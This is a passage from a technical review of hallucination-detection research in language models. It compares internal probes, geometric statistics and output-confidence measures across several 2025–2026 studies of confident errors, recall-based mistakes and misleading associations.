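Probes did much better than confidence on HaluBench, where the prompt does not contain the answers. Two supervised probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama model had AUROCs of about 0.91, compared with 0.56 for mean log-probability. But the text-only control scored 0.77, so the wording of the answers again explains part of the probes' success. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, the same two probes scored 0.46 and 0.47, slightly below chance.

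The log-probability figures are also hard to interpret as output confidence. Each dataset has a fixed size and label balance, which suggests that the answers came with the dataset rather than from the tested models. If so, log-probability measures how probable a model rates an answer it did not generate. The gap between 0.91 and 0.56 shows that supervised probes beat this measure on HaluBench, but it is weak evidence about a model's confidence in the answers it generates.

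A dataset can also mislead by mixing different kinds of fault. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, examined three statistics that need no training. The *hidden score* measures how large a volume the hidden states of a text span:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det\big(HH^{\top}\big)$$

Here $H$ stacks the hidden states of the $m$ tokens at one layer. *Matrix entropy* measures how evenly the states spread over different directions, and the *attention score* measures how strongly each token attends to itself. The researchers wrote question-and-answer texts about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, then added one fault at a time and ran the texts through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The AUROCs below are for the most severe version of each fault across all three subjects, at the best layer.

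| Fault in the answer | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedging, such as "maybe" | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Several contradictory answers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

All three statistics responded more strongly to irrelevance than to factual error, and slightly more strongly to hedging than to factual error. A detector based on them could therefore do well on a dataset that includes irrelevant or hedged answers and still be poor at finding wrong facts. The researchers inserted the hedges, so the result concerns expressed doubt rather than output confidence. If a model hedges when it is unsure, however, these statistics would still be linked to its confidence.

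The hidden score was weak at detecting wrong numbers partly because its typical value varied between subjects. Its AUROC was 0.92 for multiplication alone, but pooling the subjects obscured the difference between correct and wrong numbers. To correct this, Yeats and colleagues changed the stated number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and measured how far the original number's score stood out from the scores of the altered ones. For the smallest errors, the AUROC on the pooled data rose from 0.56 to 0.96. Researchers could make the same comparison with token probabilities, by checking whether the model gives the stated number a higher probability than the numbers around it, but the study did not include that baseline.

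## What separates right from wrong answers given with equal confidence

Confident errors matter most for testing the claim that internal signatures of error reduce to output confidence. If the claim holds, no signature can distinguish wrong answers given with 95% confidence from right answers given with the same confidence. Low-confidence errors provide little evidence about whether a signature adds information, because the signature and the low confidence usually both indicate an error.

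### Confident errors about known facts

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on questions that the model can also answer correctly. They used TriviaQA and Natural Questions to test base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, as well as a 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

They counted a fact as known if the model produced the exact answer six times, once with the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness. They then asked the question again after a preamble. One preamble imitated a child who wanted help with a school project. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, who only needed to pass a hard test. They called a wrong answer after a preamble a hallucination despite knowledge. They discarded 10% to 45% of these cases to exclude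 synonyms and other near matches.

They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold $T$ that minimised

$$\#\{\text{wrong answers more certain than } T\} + \#\{\text{right answers less certain than } T\}$$

The confidence threshold was set on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which made it stricter than the natural mix would have, but 10% to 40% of hallucinations still exceeded it. For the base Mistral model with the child preamble, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of hallucinations were above it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.9.

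Many of the same questions produced confident errors after both preambles, so these errors are not just random. For the instruction-tuned Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors shared 36% of their combined members, compared with 8% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

Confident errors clearly exist, but they do not by themselves refute the reduction claim. Simhi and colleagues did not test an internal signature, and they used a confidence threshold rather than matching answers on confidence, so an error at 0.55 and a correct answer at 0.99 both count as certain. Correct answers were still more certain overall. A defender of the claim could also question the confidence measure, because the first token of a wrong answer may be probable only because it also begins the right one. The Alice and Bob preamble describes Alice as the smarter student and has Bob answer,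 so the model may be confidently predicting a weak student's mistake.

### Wrong answers with probability left on the right one

Yeom and colleagues measured how much probability a model gives to the right answer when it answers wrongly. They added up the probabilities of all first tokens that could begin an accepted form of that answer:

$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} p(v \mid q)$$

Here $S$ is the set of those tokens. A wrong answer with $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2 is a *commitment failure*. In nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose with size, from 16% in the smallest model of each family to 41% in the largest Qwen and 47% in the largest Llama.

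About 80% of commitment failures began with a token of the right answer and then diverged, as when the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine". In these cases, first-token probability measures confidence in "Adam" rather than in the full name, which supports the objection to using it as a measure of certainty.

In the other 20%, the model's first token belonged to a different answer. For a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the researchers compared 128 such failures with 840 correct answers that also had a $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2. The right answer's most probable first token had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They describe the groups as matched and conclude that the model spreads its probability over more wordings of the right answer when it fails.

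An appendix to the paper shows that the groups were not closely matched. $P_{\text{mass}}$ averaged about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers, so the gap came mostly from the total probability and not from how it was spread. Part of the gap also follows by definition, because a correct token with a probability above 0.5 would have ranked first. The effective number of wordings, $(\sum p)^2 / \sum p^2$, measures spread directly. It is 1 if one token has all the probability and 2 if two tokens share it equally. It averaged 1.31 in the failures and 1.16 in the correct answers, a difference of only 0.32 standard deviations.

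A better comparison in another appendix sorts all answers with a $P_{\text{mass}}$ of at least 0.2 into bands. The table gives the share of wrong answers of either kind, leaving out 31 answers with a very wide spread.

| $P_{\text{mass}}$ | Wrong, at most 1.5 effective wordings | Wrong, 1.5 to 2.5 effective wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 73.9% of 199 | 83.3% of 36 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 58.6% of 174 | 62.5% of 32 |
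| 0.6 to 0.8 | 43.3% of 178 | 56.5% of 23 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 31.2% of 756 | 29.5% of 78 |

In the first three bands, answers with more spread were wrong more often, by 4 to 13 percentage points, but those groups are small. The highest band showed no such difference. Spread also explains few errors in large chat models. Adding up the probabilities of tokens with the same meaning and choosing the meaning with the highest total corrected only about 2% of the first-token failures in the two largest instruction-tuned models.

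These results are consistent with the reduction claim, because both the total and the spread are properties of the output distribution. They show that the top probability leaves out some of the information in that distribution, but they don't show that the model's internals contain anything more. They also suggest that confident errors become more common in larger instruction-tuned models. Among first-token failures, the average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, while in base models it stayed near 0.30.

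### Unanimous answers to financial questions

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the reduction claim. Wang gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B excerpts from company filings and asked questions that required finding one to three figures and calculating something from them, such as a percentage change. About 6,100 questions came from the FinQA dataset and 1,138 from TAT-QA. The models reasoned in writing before giving a number, and a program compared that number with the reference answer, allowing a 2% error and differences of scale such as 0.05 for 5%.

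Wang measured confidence by having the model answer each question eight more times with some randomness, and called the original answer confident if all eight new answers agreed with it. On FinQA, 15% to 23% of these confident answers were wrong, depending on the model.

His probe was a logistic regression on the hidden states from a layer two thirds of the way through the model, averaged over every token of the response. He compared it with four output measures. Three were log-probabilities: the average over the whole response, and the average and the minimum over the final answer. The fourth, *P(True)*, is the probability of "True" rather than "False" when the model is asked to judge its own answer. He also trained a classifier that combined all four measures, and a second probe that used only the last token of the prompt, before the model began its response. He kept questions about the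 same filing together in either the training or the test data.

The table gives AUROCs among the unanimous answers.

| Model and dataset | Wrong answers | Best single output measure | Output measures combined | Probe before the response | Probe on the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, FinQA | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama, FinQA | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
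| Gemma, FinQA | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, TAT-QA | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.592 | 0.687 |
| Llama, TAT-QA | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.613 | 0.708 |
| Gemma, TAT-QA | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.640 | 0.684 |

On FinQA, the probe on the response outperformed the best single output measure by 0.13 to 0.15 and the combined classifier by 0.11 to 0.16, and all the 95% intervals excluded zero. Removing responses in which the model declined to answer changed the lead over the best single measure by about 0.01. On TAT-QA, which had far fewer errors, the lead was 0.06 to 0.12, and two of the three intervals included zero.

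Wang also combined the probe with the output measures, which shows how much the probe adds across all answers, not just the unanimous ones. On FinQA, it added 0.089 for Qwen, 0.043 for Llama and 0.072 for Gemma. On TAT-QA, it added between 0.010 and 0.023. The baseline did not include agreement among samples, which predicted Llama's errors better than the probe did.

On FinQA, the probe still predicts errors when all eight samples agree, so its signal does not reduce to confidence measured by agreement among samples. The probe also outperforms the combined classifier, which is evidence against reducing its signal to the other output measures.

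### What unanimity leaves unmatched

Eight matching samples do not guarantee that the model is certain. If it gives its main answer 90% of the time, all eight samples will match 43% of the time. Wang's sampling settings also made matches more likely, because they favoured probable tokens and dropped the least probable ones. With those settings applied in the usual order, a model split 73% to 27% between two tokens will pick the more probable one every time.

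The log-probabilities may not reflect such a step either. The final answer often repeats a number from the reasoning, so its tokens can be highly probable even if an earlier step was doubtful. Averaging over the whole response also obscures the doubtful step, because one token with a probability of 0.6 among 200 otherwise certain tokens lowers the average log-probability by less than 0.003. The probe averages over the response too, but later hidden states can carry information from the doubtful step. A defender of the reduction claim can therefore argue that the probe detects uncertainty that the output measures do not capture. Including the lowest token probability from the reasoning in the baseline would test this.

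Wang checked for leftover confidence by removing the linear effect of every confidence measure. The probe's score still correlated with correctness on FinQA, at 0.23 to 0.38. This makes the measured confidence an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out doubt that none of the measures captured.

The type of question is probably a more serious confound. On FinQA, the probe that read only the prompt, and so had no information about the particular answer, achieved most of the advantage. It may have detected kinds of calculation that the model often gets wrong. Reading the response raised the AUROC by about 0.04 for Qwen and Gemma and hardly at all for Llama.

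Other results also suggest that the probes relied on features of the question. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on a randomly initialised copy of Qwen had an AUROC of 0.625. Because that copy had learned nothing, the probe can only have used surface features of the text. A baseline at layer 0, which contains information about the tokens but not their context, had an AUROC of about 0.62 to 0.67. When Wang tested a probe trained on one dataset on the other, its AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.16, typically to below that of the output measures for the dataset it was tested on.

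Even if the probe only detects hard questions, the reduction claim as defined is false for this dataset, because the probe predicts errors that confidence does not. But a defender of the claim can reply that anyone could get this information by reading the question, so the probe's success isn't evidence that the model internally represents its own mistake.

The errors also differ from failures of recall, because the excerpt contained the figures the models needed. Wang sorted the unanimous errors on FinQA by comparing each response with the reference calculation. In a computation error, the model used the right figures but reached a wrong value. In a selection error, it left out at least one figure it needed. The table lists separate values for the models in the order Qwen, Llama, Gemma.

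| Type of error | Share of unanimous errors | AUROC of probe | AUROC of combined output measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 38% to 53% | 0.73, 0.70, 0.74 | 0.56, 0.50, 0.56 |
| Selection | 27% to 38% | 0.76, 0.66, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.57, 0.69 |
| Wrong sign | 11% to 12% | 0.76, 0.74, 0.81 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.61 |

The probe's advantage was largest on computation and sign errors, where the model had usually found the right figures. It was smaller on selection errors, which are closer to retrieving the wrong fact, so it is uncertain whether the advantage of 0.13 to 0.15 would carry over to a question such as what the capital of Australia is.

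### Distance from memorised facts

To avoid uncertainty about what a model knows, Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026) invented the facts they tested in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*. They paired 1,600 made-up identifiers, such as E000836, with random five-digit codes and used LoRA adapters to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the pairs. They then asked the model about both trained and untrained identifiers. With an adapter active, the model produced a code even for untrained identifiers, for which it had nothing to recall.

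For each trained identifier $i$, they averaged the final-layer hidden states from several wordings of the question to get a reference point $m_i$. Their signature is the distance from the hidden state of a new query, just before the first digit, to the nearest reference point:

$$\delta(x) = \min_i \lVert h(x) - m_i \rVert$$

They compared it with the entropy over the digits on 450 queries. The table shows the averages for four of the five query types.

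| Query | Accuracy | Entropy | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained identifier, familiar wording | 100% | 0.000 | 22 |
| Trained identifier, new wording | 100% | 0.000 | 35 |
| Trained identifier, conflicting code in the prompt | 32% | 0.111 | 102 |
| Untrained identifier | 0% | 0.382 | 133 |

Over all queries, distance had an AUROC of 0.993 and entropy had one of 0.968, but the difference was larger on confident errors. About 13% of the codes for untrained identifiers had near-zero entropy, like the correct answers, yet distance separated the two groups completely. It was below 32 for trained identifiers with familiar wording and above 104 for untrained ones. The hidden state therefore contained information that separated right from wrong answers even when their entropy was equal.

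Entropy separated correct answers from errors on untrained identifiers with an AUROC of 0.981. The researchers also report that a threshold on entropy would have to reject 99.5% of correct answers to catch every one of these errors, whereas a threshold on distance would reject none. The 99.5% figure makes entropy look much worse than it is, because the single most confident error determines the threshold.

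A defender's best reply is that distance may measure only whether the model has seen an identifier before, since the model answered correctly for every trained identifier and wrongly for every untrained one. The queries with a conflicting code separate familiarity from correctness, because the model had seen all those identifiers but answered only 32% correctly. On those queries, distance and the other measures taken at the first digit had AUROCs below 0.75. Brzezinka found something similar with real people and places, where MLP activity separated famous from invented names but added little about which answers were right. In both studies, the internal signal carries information beyond output confidence, but it is not a general signal of correctness.

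Distance also has an advantage because its reference points come from facts that the researchers know the model has learned. A query worded like the ones used to compute a reference point will lie close to it. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because distances were also low for new wordings.

The result also depended on the training method and the layer. With a second adapter, trained differently, the AUROC of distance was 0.728 at the final layer but about 0.97 at layers 29 and 30. An ordinary linear probe did slightly worse than entropy with the first adapter (0.964 against 0.967) and much better with the second (0.982 against 0.623).

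Liang and colleagues also tested the original model, without an adapter, on 196 ordinary factual questions. Distance had an AUROC of 1.000, and entropy had 0.622. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, distance had 0.858 and entropy had 0.656. These results suggest that distance's advantage over entropy is not limited to invented codes. But familiarity could still explain the advantage wherever the model's errors concern facts it never learned.

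### First-order and second-order confidence

Decision neuroscience offers one reason to expect a signal beyond output confidence. In 2017, Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw distinguished *first-order confidence*, which comes from the same signal that produced the decision, from *second-order confidence*, which comes from a partly separate evaluation that can disagree with the decision. For example, people sometimes recognise that the name they came up with is wrong even though they can't recall the right one.

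Answer-token probability is a first-order measure, because it comes from the same probabilities that select the answer. If a model always emits its most probable token, those probabilities can't rank a different token higher. A low probability can still indicate an error, since a token chosen with a probability of 0.3 is probably wrong. But answer-token probability can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one with the same probability, whereas a second-order signal might.

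*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, March 2026) examines where a model's stated confidence comes from. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a TriviaQA question with the answer it had produced earlier, then asked it to rate its confidence. They focused on the newline straight after the answer, where the model has processed the question and answer but not the request for a rating. Any confidence signal there must therefore arise without the request.

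Several interventions showed that the newline's hidden state affects the rating:

- Adding a high-confidence or low-confidence vector there raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering the next token had no effect, and neither did steering the token from which the model had generated its answer.
- When the researchers replaced the newline's hidden state with one from a question on which the model had reported low confidence, a high rating fell. The reverse swap raised a low rating.
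- In a short version of the prompt, blocking the link from the last token to the newline changed about 21% of ratings. Blocking the links from the last token to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token.

Six measures of token log-probability together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the newline explained 38%. Stated confidence therefore reflects much more than token probabilities, which fits the second-order account.

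However, the extra information may not be about correctness. A defender of the reduction claim could attribute the remaining variance to how the model uses the rating scale or how familiar the topic is. The variance analysis cannot rule this out because it predicts the rating rather than whether the answer is correct. Average log-probability predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence.

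Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, give another reason not to equate a model's stated confidence with knowledge of whether it is correct. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answered a question correctly over 50 samples, and another to predict the confidence it stated when asked only for a rating. In Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance on test questions and the confidence probe up to 85%. Yet the probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

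Steering along a stated-confidence direction also changed the models' stated confidence. Mistral-7B's average on TriviaQA was 56% without steering, and the strongest interventions moved it to 35% or 95%. Miao and Ungar then computed a confidence direction and an accuracy direction by subtracting average hidden states. The cosine between them was as high as +0.26 when Qwen only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and gave a rating in the same response. A confidence direction found with one prompt may therefore relate differently to accuracy under another prompt.

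Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still use the same information. If two dimensions of the hidden state always have the same value, a probe with weights $(1, 0)$ on those dimensions gives the same scores as a probe with weights $(0, 1)$. Real hidden states contain many correlated dimensions, so comparing the probes' predictions would be more informative than comparing their weights. The accuracy probe may also partly measure output confidence, because a model that gives the correct answer in 90% of samples has at least 90% agreement among its samples.

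### Detecting and correcting errors on a second look

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence for a second-order signal. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions with 75.5% accuracy and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each answer, asked whether it was correct, and had it answer again. Accuracy rose to 79.2%. The model always emitted its most probable token, so random resampling cannot explain the improvement.

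Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Among the wrong answers, stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.737), but log-probability did no better than chance (0.481). A probe on the newline after the answer was the best predictor of the three, with an AUROC of 0.958.

These figures allow a rough comparison at equal confidence. Suppose Gemma rejects about 32% of its errors at every level of log-probability, as an AUROC near 0.5 suggests. If the reduction claim were true, it would also reject about 32% of its correct answers at each level, but it rejected only 2% of them overall. About 84% of rejected answers were wrong, against 18% of accepted ones. The model's verdict therefore almost certainly provides information about correctness beyond the answer's log-probability. Assuming a constant rejection rate is a simplification, but the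 assumption would have to be very wrong to reverse this conclusion.

Someone who thinks the signal reduces to the model's outputs can reply that the verdict is itself an output, since anyone can ask the model a second question and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" without examining its hidden states. The researchers also trained the probe to predict the verdict, not the truth, which makes its success less impressive. Its score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict. The result therefore counts against reducing the signal to the probability of the original answer, but not against reducing it to everything the model would output if asked.

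The interventions show that the newline can contribute to the model's verdict on an answer. The researchers measured error detection with $d'$, which is zero when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Replacing the answer's tokens with averaged ones reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09, and restoring only the newline's original hidden state at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89. Replacing the newline's hidden state with an average had no effect by itself, but it reduced error detection when the researchers did the same to the answer's last token, so the two positions seem to carry overlapping information.

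Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether successful corrections could be predicted. In 856 cases, Gemma answered wrongly and then changed its answer, and about a third of the new answers were right. A predictor that used log-probability, stated confidence and the strength of the verdict did no better than chance at identifying the right ones (AUROC 0.475), while the newline probe had an AUROC of 0.614. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.568 and 0.774. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model internally represents whether it can correct the error. The newline's hidden state still improved the prediction after they added a separate probe's estimate of whether the model knew the answer.

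The output distribution may explain this result too. The baseline included the log-probability of the first answer but not the probabilities of the alternatives. A model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one is more likely to correct itself than a model that assigns 0.5 to a wrong answer and spreads the rest over dozens of alternatives. The probe might be detecting this difference, which the probability of the second most likely answer would also show.

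## Recall of stored associations versus truth

A signature that separates right from wrong answers at equal confidence may track whether the model retrieved something it had learned about the subject rather than whether the answer is true. Retrieved associations are often correct, so a signature of recall would predict correctness fairly well, but it would miss wrong answers that also come from retrieved associations.

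### Three things a signature might track

*Recall* here means answering from an association with the subject that the model stored during training, whether or not that association answers the question. Output confidence, recall and truth usually occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A model can be confident without recalling anything about the subject. For example, the wording of the religion prompts that Saynova and colleagues identified can make "Islam" probable even when the model has stored nothing about the person.

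Recall can also produce a false answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". The association is real and strong, but it is not about where he was born.

A model may give a true answer without recalling anything. If it has stored nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston, it may guess that she was born in Portland, and such guesses will occasionally be right.

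The Obama and Johnston prompts come from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which Cheang, Chan and colleagues released in October 2025 and revised for publication in July 2026. The paper also gives "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago" as an example of a correct answer, but Obama taught law in Chicago and studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts. This is therefore another error based on a strong association.

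### Associated and unassociated errors

Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people listed in Wikidata. They then divided the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject. For every error, they blocked attention from the subject to the last token and compared the output distribution before ($p$) and after ($q$), using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

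$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}$. The divergence is 0 if blocking changes nothing and at most 1 bit. An error is *associated* if its divergence is higher than the average for correct answers, and *unassociated* otherwise.

| Answers | LLaMA | Mistral |
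|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated errors make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's. To count as associated, an error must depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers would also fall below this threshold, so some "unassociated" errors probably still depend on a weaker association.

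The divergence also depends on confidence. If the subject raises the probability of one answer from almost zero to 0.9, and blocking attention removes the whole increase, the divergence is 0.76 bits. If the subject raises the probability only to 0.3, the divergence is 0.17 bits, although the answer depends entirely on the subject in both cases. Grouping errors this way therefore partly groups them by confidence.

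### Information flow and geometry

To test whether associated errors arise in the same way as correct answers, the researchers separately corrupted the subject's hidden states, blocked attention from the subject to the last token in windows of five layers, and corrupted the last token's hidden state. Each intervention changed the output about as much, and at similar layers, for associated errors as for correct answers, but much less for unassociated errors.

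The attention result follows largely from how they defined the groups, as they acknowledge. They treat the other two interventions as independent confirmation, but corrupting the subject's states is not fully independent either. Information from those states reaches the last token through attention, so an answer that changes when that route is blocked will usually also change when the states are corrupted.

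Other measurements fit the same pattern. In LLaMA, the subject's hidden states had about the same average length for associated errors as for correct answers, but were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in layers 10 to 15. Attention's contribution from the subject to the last token was also as large in associated errors as in correct answers. This is a problem for Yuksekgonul and colleagues' proposal to detect errors from attention to the subject, since that attention is strong in both cases.

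The last token's hidden states show the difference most clearly. In early layers, the average cosine similarity between states within each group was about 0.9. By layer 25 of LLaMA, it had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to how much information about the subject reaches the last token. When Obama's name contributes a lot, the state moves away from those for other people, but when it contributes little, the state stays close to one shared by all prompts with the same template.

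The silhouette coefficient measures the separation between groups and is near 0 when they overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The coefficient between unassociated errors and correct answers was 0.40 in LLaMA and 0.33 in Mistral. The coefficient between associated errors and correct answers was 0.002 in LLaMA and −0.001 in Mistral.

### Detection scores and the pooled average

The researchers then trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, and tested them on 200 of each. The table gives average AUROCs over five random splits.

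| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

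Agreement among five sampled answers did little better on associated errors, with an AUROC of 0.62 in both models, compared with 0.84 on unassociated errors.

A single score for all errors can hide this difference. For any fixed detector, the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of its scores on the two types. If associated errors are a share $w$ of all errors, then

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{associated}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{unassociated}}$$

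Associated errors naturally make up 16% of LLaMA's errors. At that share, a detector with an AUROC of 0.69 on associated errors and 0.93 on unassociated errors would have a pooled AUROC of 0.89. If it were no better than chance on associated errors, the pooled AUROC would still be 0.86. Training on both types can also weaken a detector. When Cheang and colleagues did this, the AUROC on unassociated errors fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

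The pooled figure also depends on which subjects a dataset includes. Associated errors made up about 1% of LLaMA's errors about the least popular people, but 29% of its errors about the most popular. A detector that does well on obscure people could therefore do noticeably worse on famous ones.

### The two types also differ in confidence

Correct answers and associated errors both had low output entropy, while unassociated errors had much higher entropy. Answer probability likewise separated unassociated errors from correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.89, but did no better than chance at separating associated errors from correct answers.

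Much of the probes' success with unassociated errors could therefore come from output confidence. On these errors, the last-token probe beats answer probability by 0.07 in LLaMA and 0.03 in Mistral. The researchers did not measure how well the two perform when combined.

The associated errors provide a nearly matched comparison, because answer probability hardly distinguishes them from correct answers. The last-token probe still separates the two with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63, and both 95% intervals exclude chance. These scores are evidence against the claim that hidden states contain no information beyond answer probability, although Cheang and colleagues emphasise how low they are. The extra information may not be about truth, because a last-token state also contains the relation in the question. If associated errors are more common in questions about fathers than in questions about birth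 dates, a probe could learn that.

The overlap with confidence also weakens the paper's main conclusion, that hidden states reflect recall rather than truth. Correct answers and associated errors have strong recall and high confidence, while unassociated errors are low in both, so a signal that tracked only confidence would produce much the same geometry and detection scores. To separate recall from confidence, the researchers would need to compare associated and unassociated errors with equal output probability. Knockout results from Saynova and colleagues suggest that a difference would remain, since answers that passed the same consistency test differed sharply in how much they relied on the subject.

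Recall also limits how well refusal training works. After training to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions of that type. It refused only 28% of questions that had led to associated errors, close to its 29.5% refusal rate on questions it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions of that type.

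### Planting a misleading association

Cheang and colleagues had to infer which associations lay behind each answer, whereas Wang and colleagues created the associations themselves in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer. A person had the attribute linked to their surname with probability $\rho$, and a random one otherwise. They trained small GPT-2-style models on texts about half of these people, and also continued training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on such texts.

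The detectors were tested on questions about the birthplaces of people from the training data and of people who did not exist. For the GPT-2-style models, the nonexistent people were created by changing the middle names of real entries. Some detectors worked well when surnames carried no information ($\rho = 0$). As $\rho$ rose to 0.9, performance fell sharply for perplexity, two entropy measures, an attention score and linear probes on hidden states.

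High confidence is reasonable here. If 90% of people with a surname come from the same city, a calibrated model should give that city a probability of about 0.9 for a new person with that surname. The study counts the answer as a hallucination because the person is invented and has no birthplace. The detection task is therefore more about whether the model has seen the person before than whether its answer is true.

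The probes' failure indicates that an unfamiliar subject can produce internal activity much like that of a familiar one when part of its name predicts the answer. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete found that hidden states separated trained from untrained identifiers almost perfectly, but their identifiers gave no clue to the codes, as in the case $\rho = 0$.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on SimpleQA. They estimated the strength of an association by how often the entities in the question and the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When associations were stronger, GPT-5 and other models gave more consistent answers across samples, and detectors were worse at identifying errors in two open models. In the group with the strongest associations, most detectors were barely better than chance.

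When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model answered with the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. On a scale from 0 to 1, articles mentioning "computer scientist" had an overlap of 0.079 with those mentioning the wrong answer and 0.010 with those mentioning the right one. Adve's name had almost no overlap with either answer, so the misleading association was with her profession.

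### Misleading keywords

Associations can also cause errors when a model has learned all the relevant facts. In ScientistQA, models choose between two scientists based on a short description, and separate questions test whether the model has learned the fact that rules one out and the fact that fits the other. According to *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), one Claude configuration answered both separate questions correctly in 76% of cases. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, which accounted for 61% of all its errors. It had learned neither fact in at most 5.5% of its errors.

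*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to individual keywords. In one example, the model is asked whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. The All-Stars clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him. The researchers suggest that the model associates the record label, which fits both men, more strongly with Clapton.

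They tested part of this explanation by training three models further on invented people and varying how often one fact about each person appeared. The more often a fact appeared, the more it shifted the model's later choice towards that person. The effect ranged from small in a Llama model to large in a Ministral model. On ScientistQA, however, neutralising a keyword changed the model's preference about as much for correct answers as for wrong ones, so a strong keyword effect is not by itself a sign of error.

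Tong and colleagues therefore built a two-stage detector that first removes the keyword with the most influence on the answer, then tests how the remaining keywords affect the model's preference. If "Warner Bros. Records" caused the error, removing it gives the All-Stars clue more influence, and the model tends to switch to Stewart. If the model had chosen Stewart because of the All-Stars clue, removing that clue would leave it with no clear preference.

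A keyword detector trained on these responses had an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.1-8B on ScientistQA questions where the model knew the facts. Three detectors based on hidden states scored 0.57 to 0.73, and three based on uncertainty scored 0.52 to 0.59. Without further training, the keyword detector reached 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. On school mathematics it scored 0.75, below the 0.81 of the best hidden-state method, possibly because errors in mathematics rarely come from one misleading phrase.

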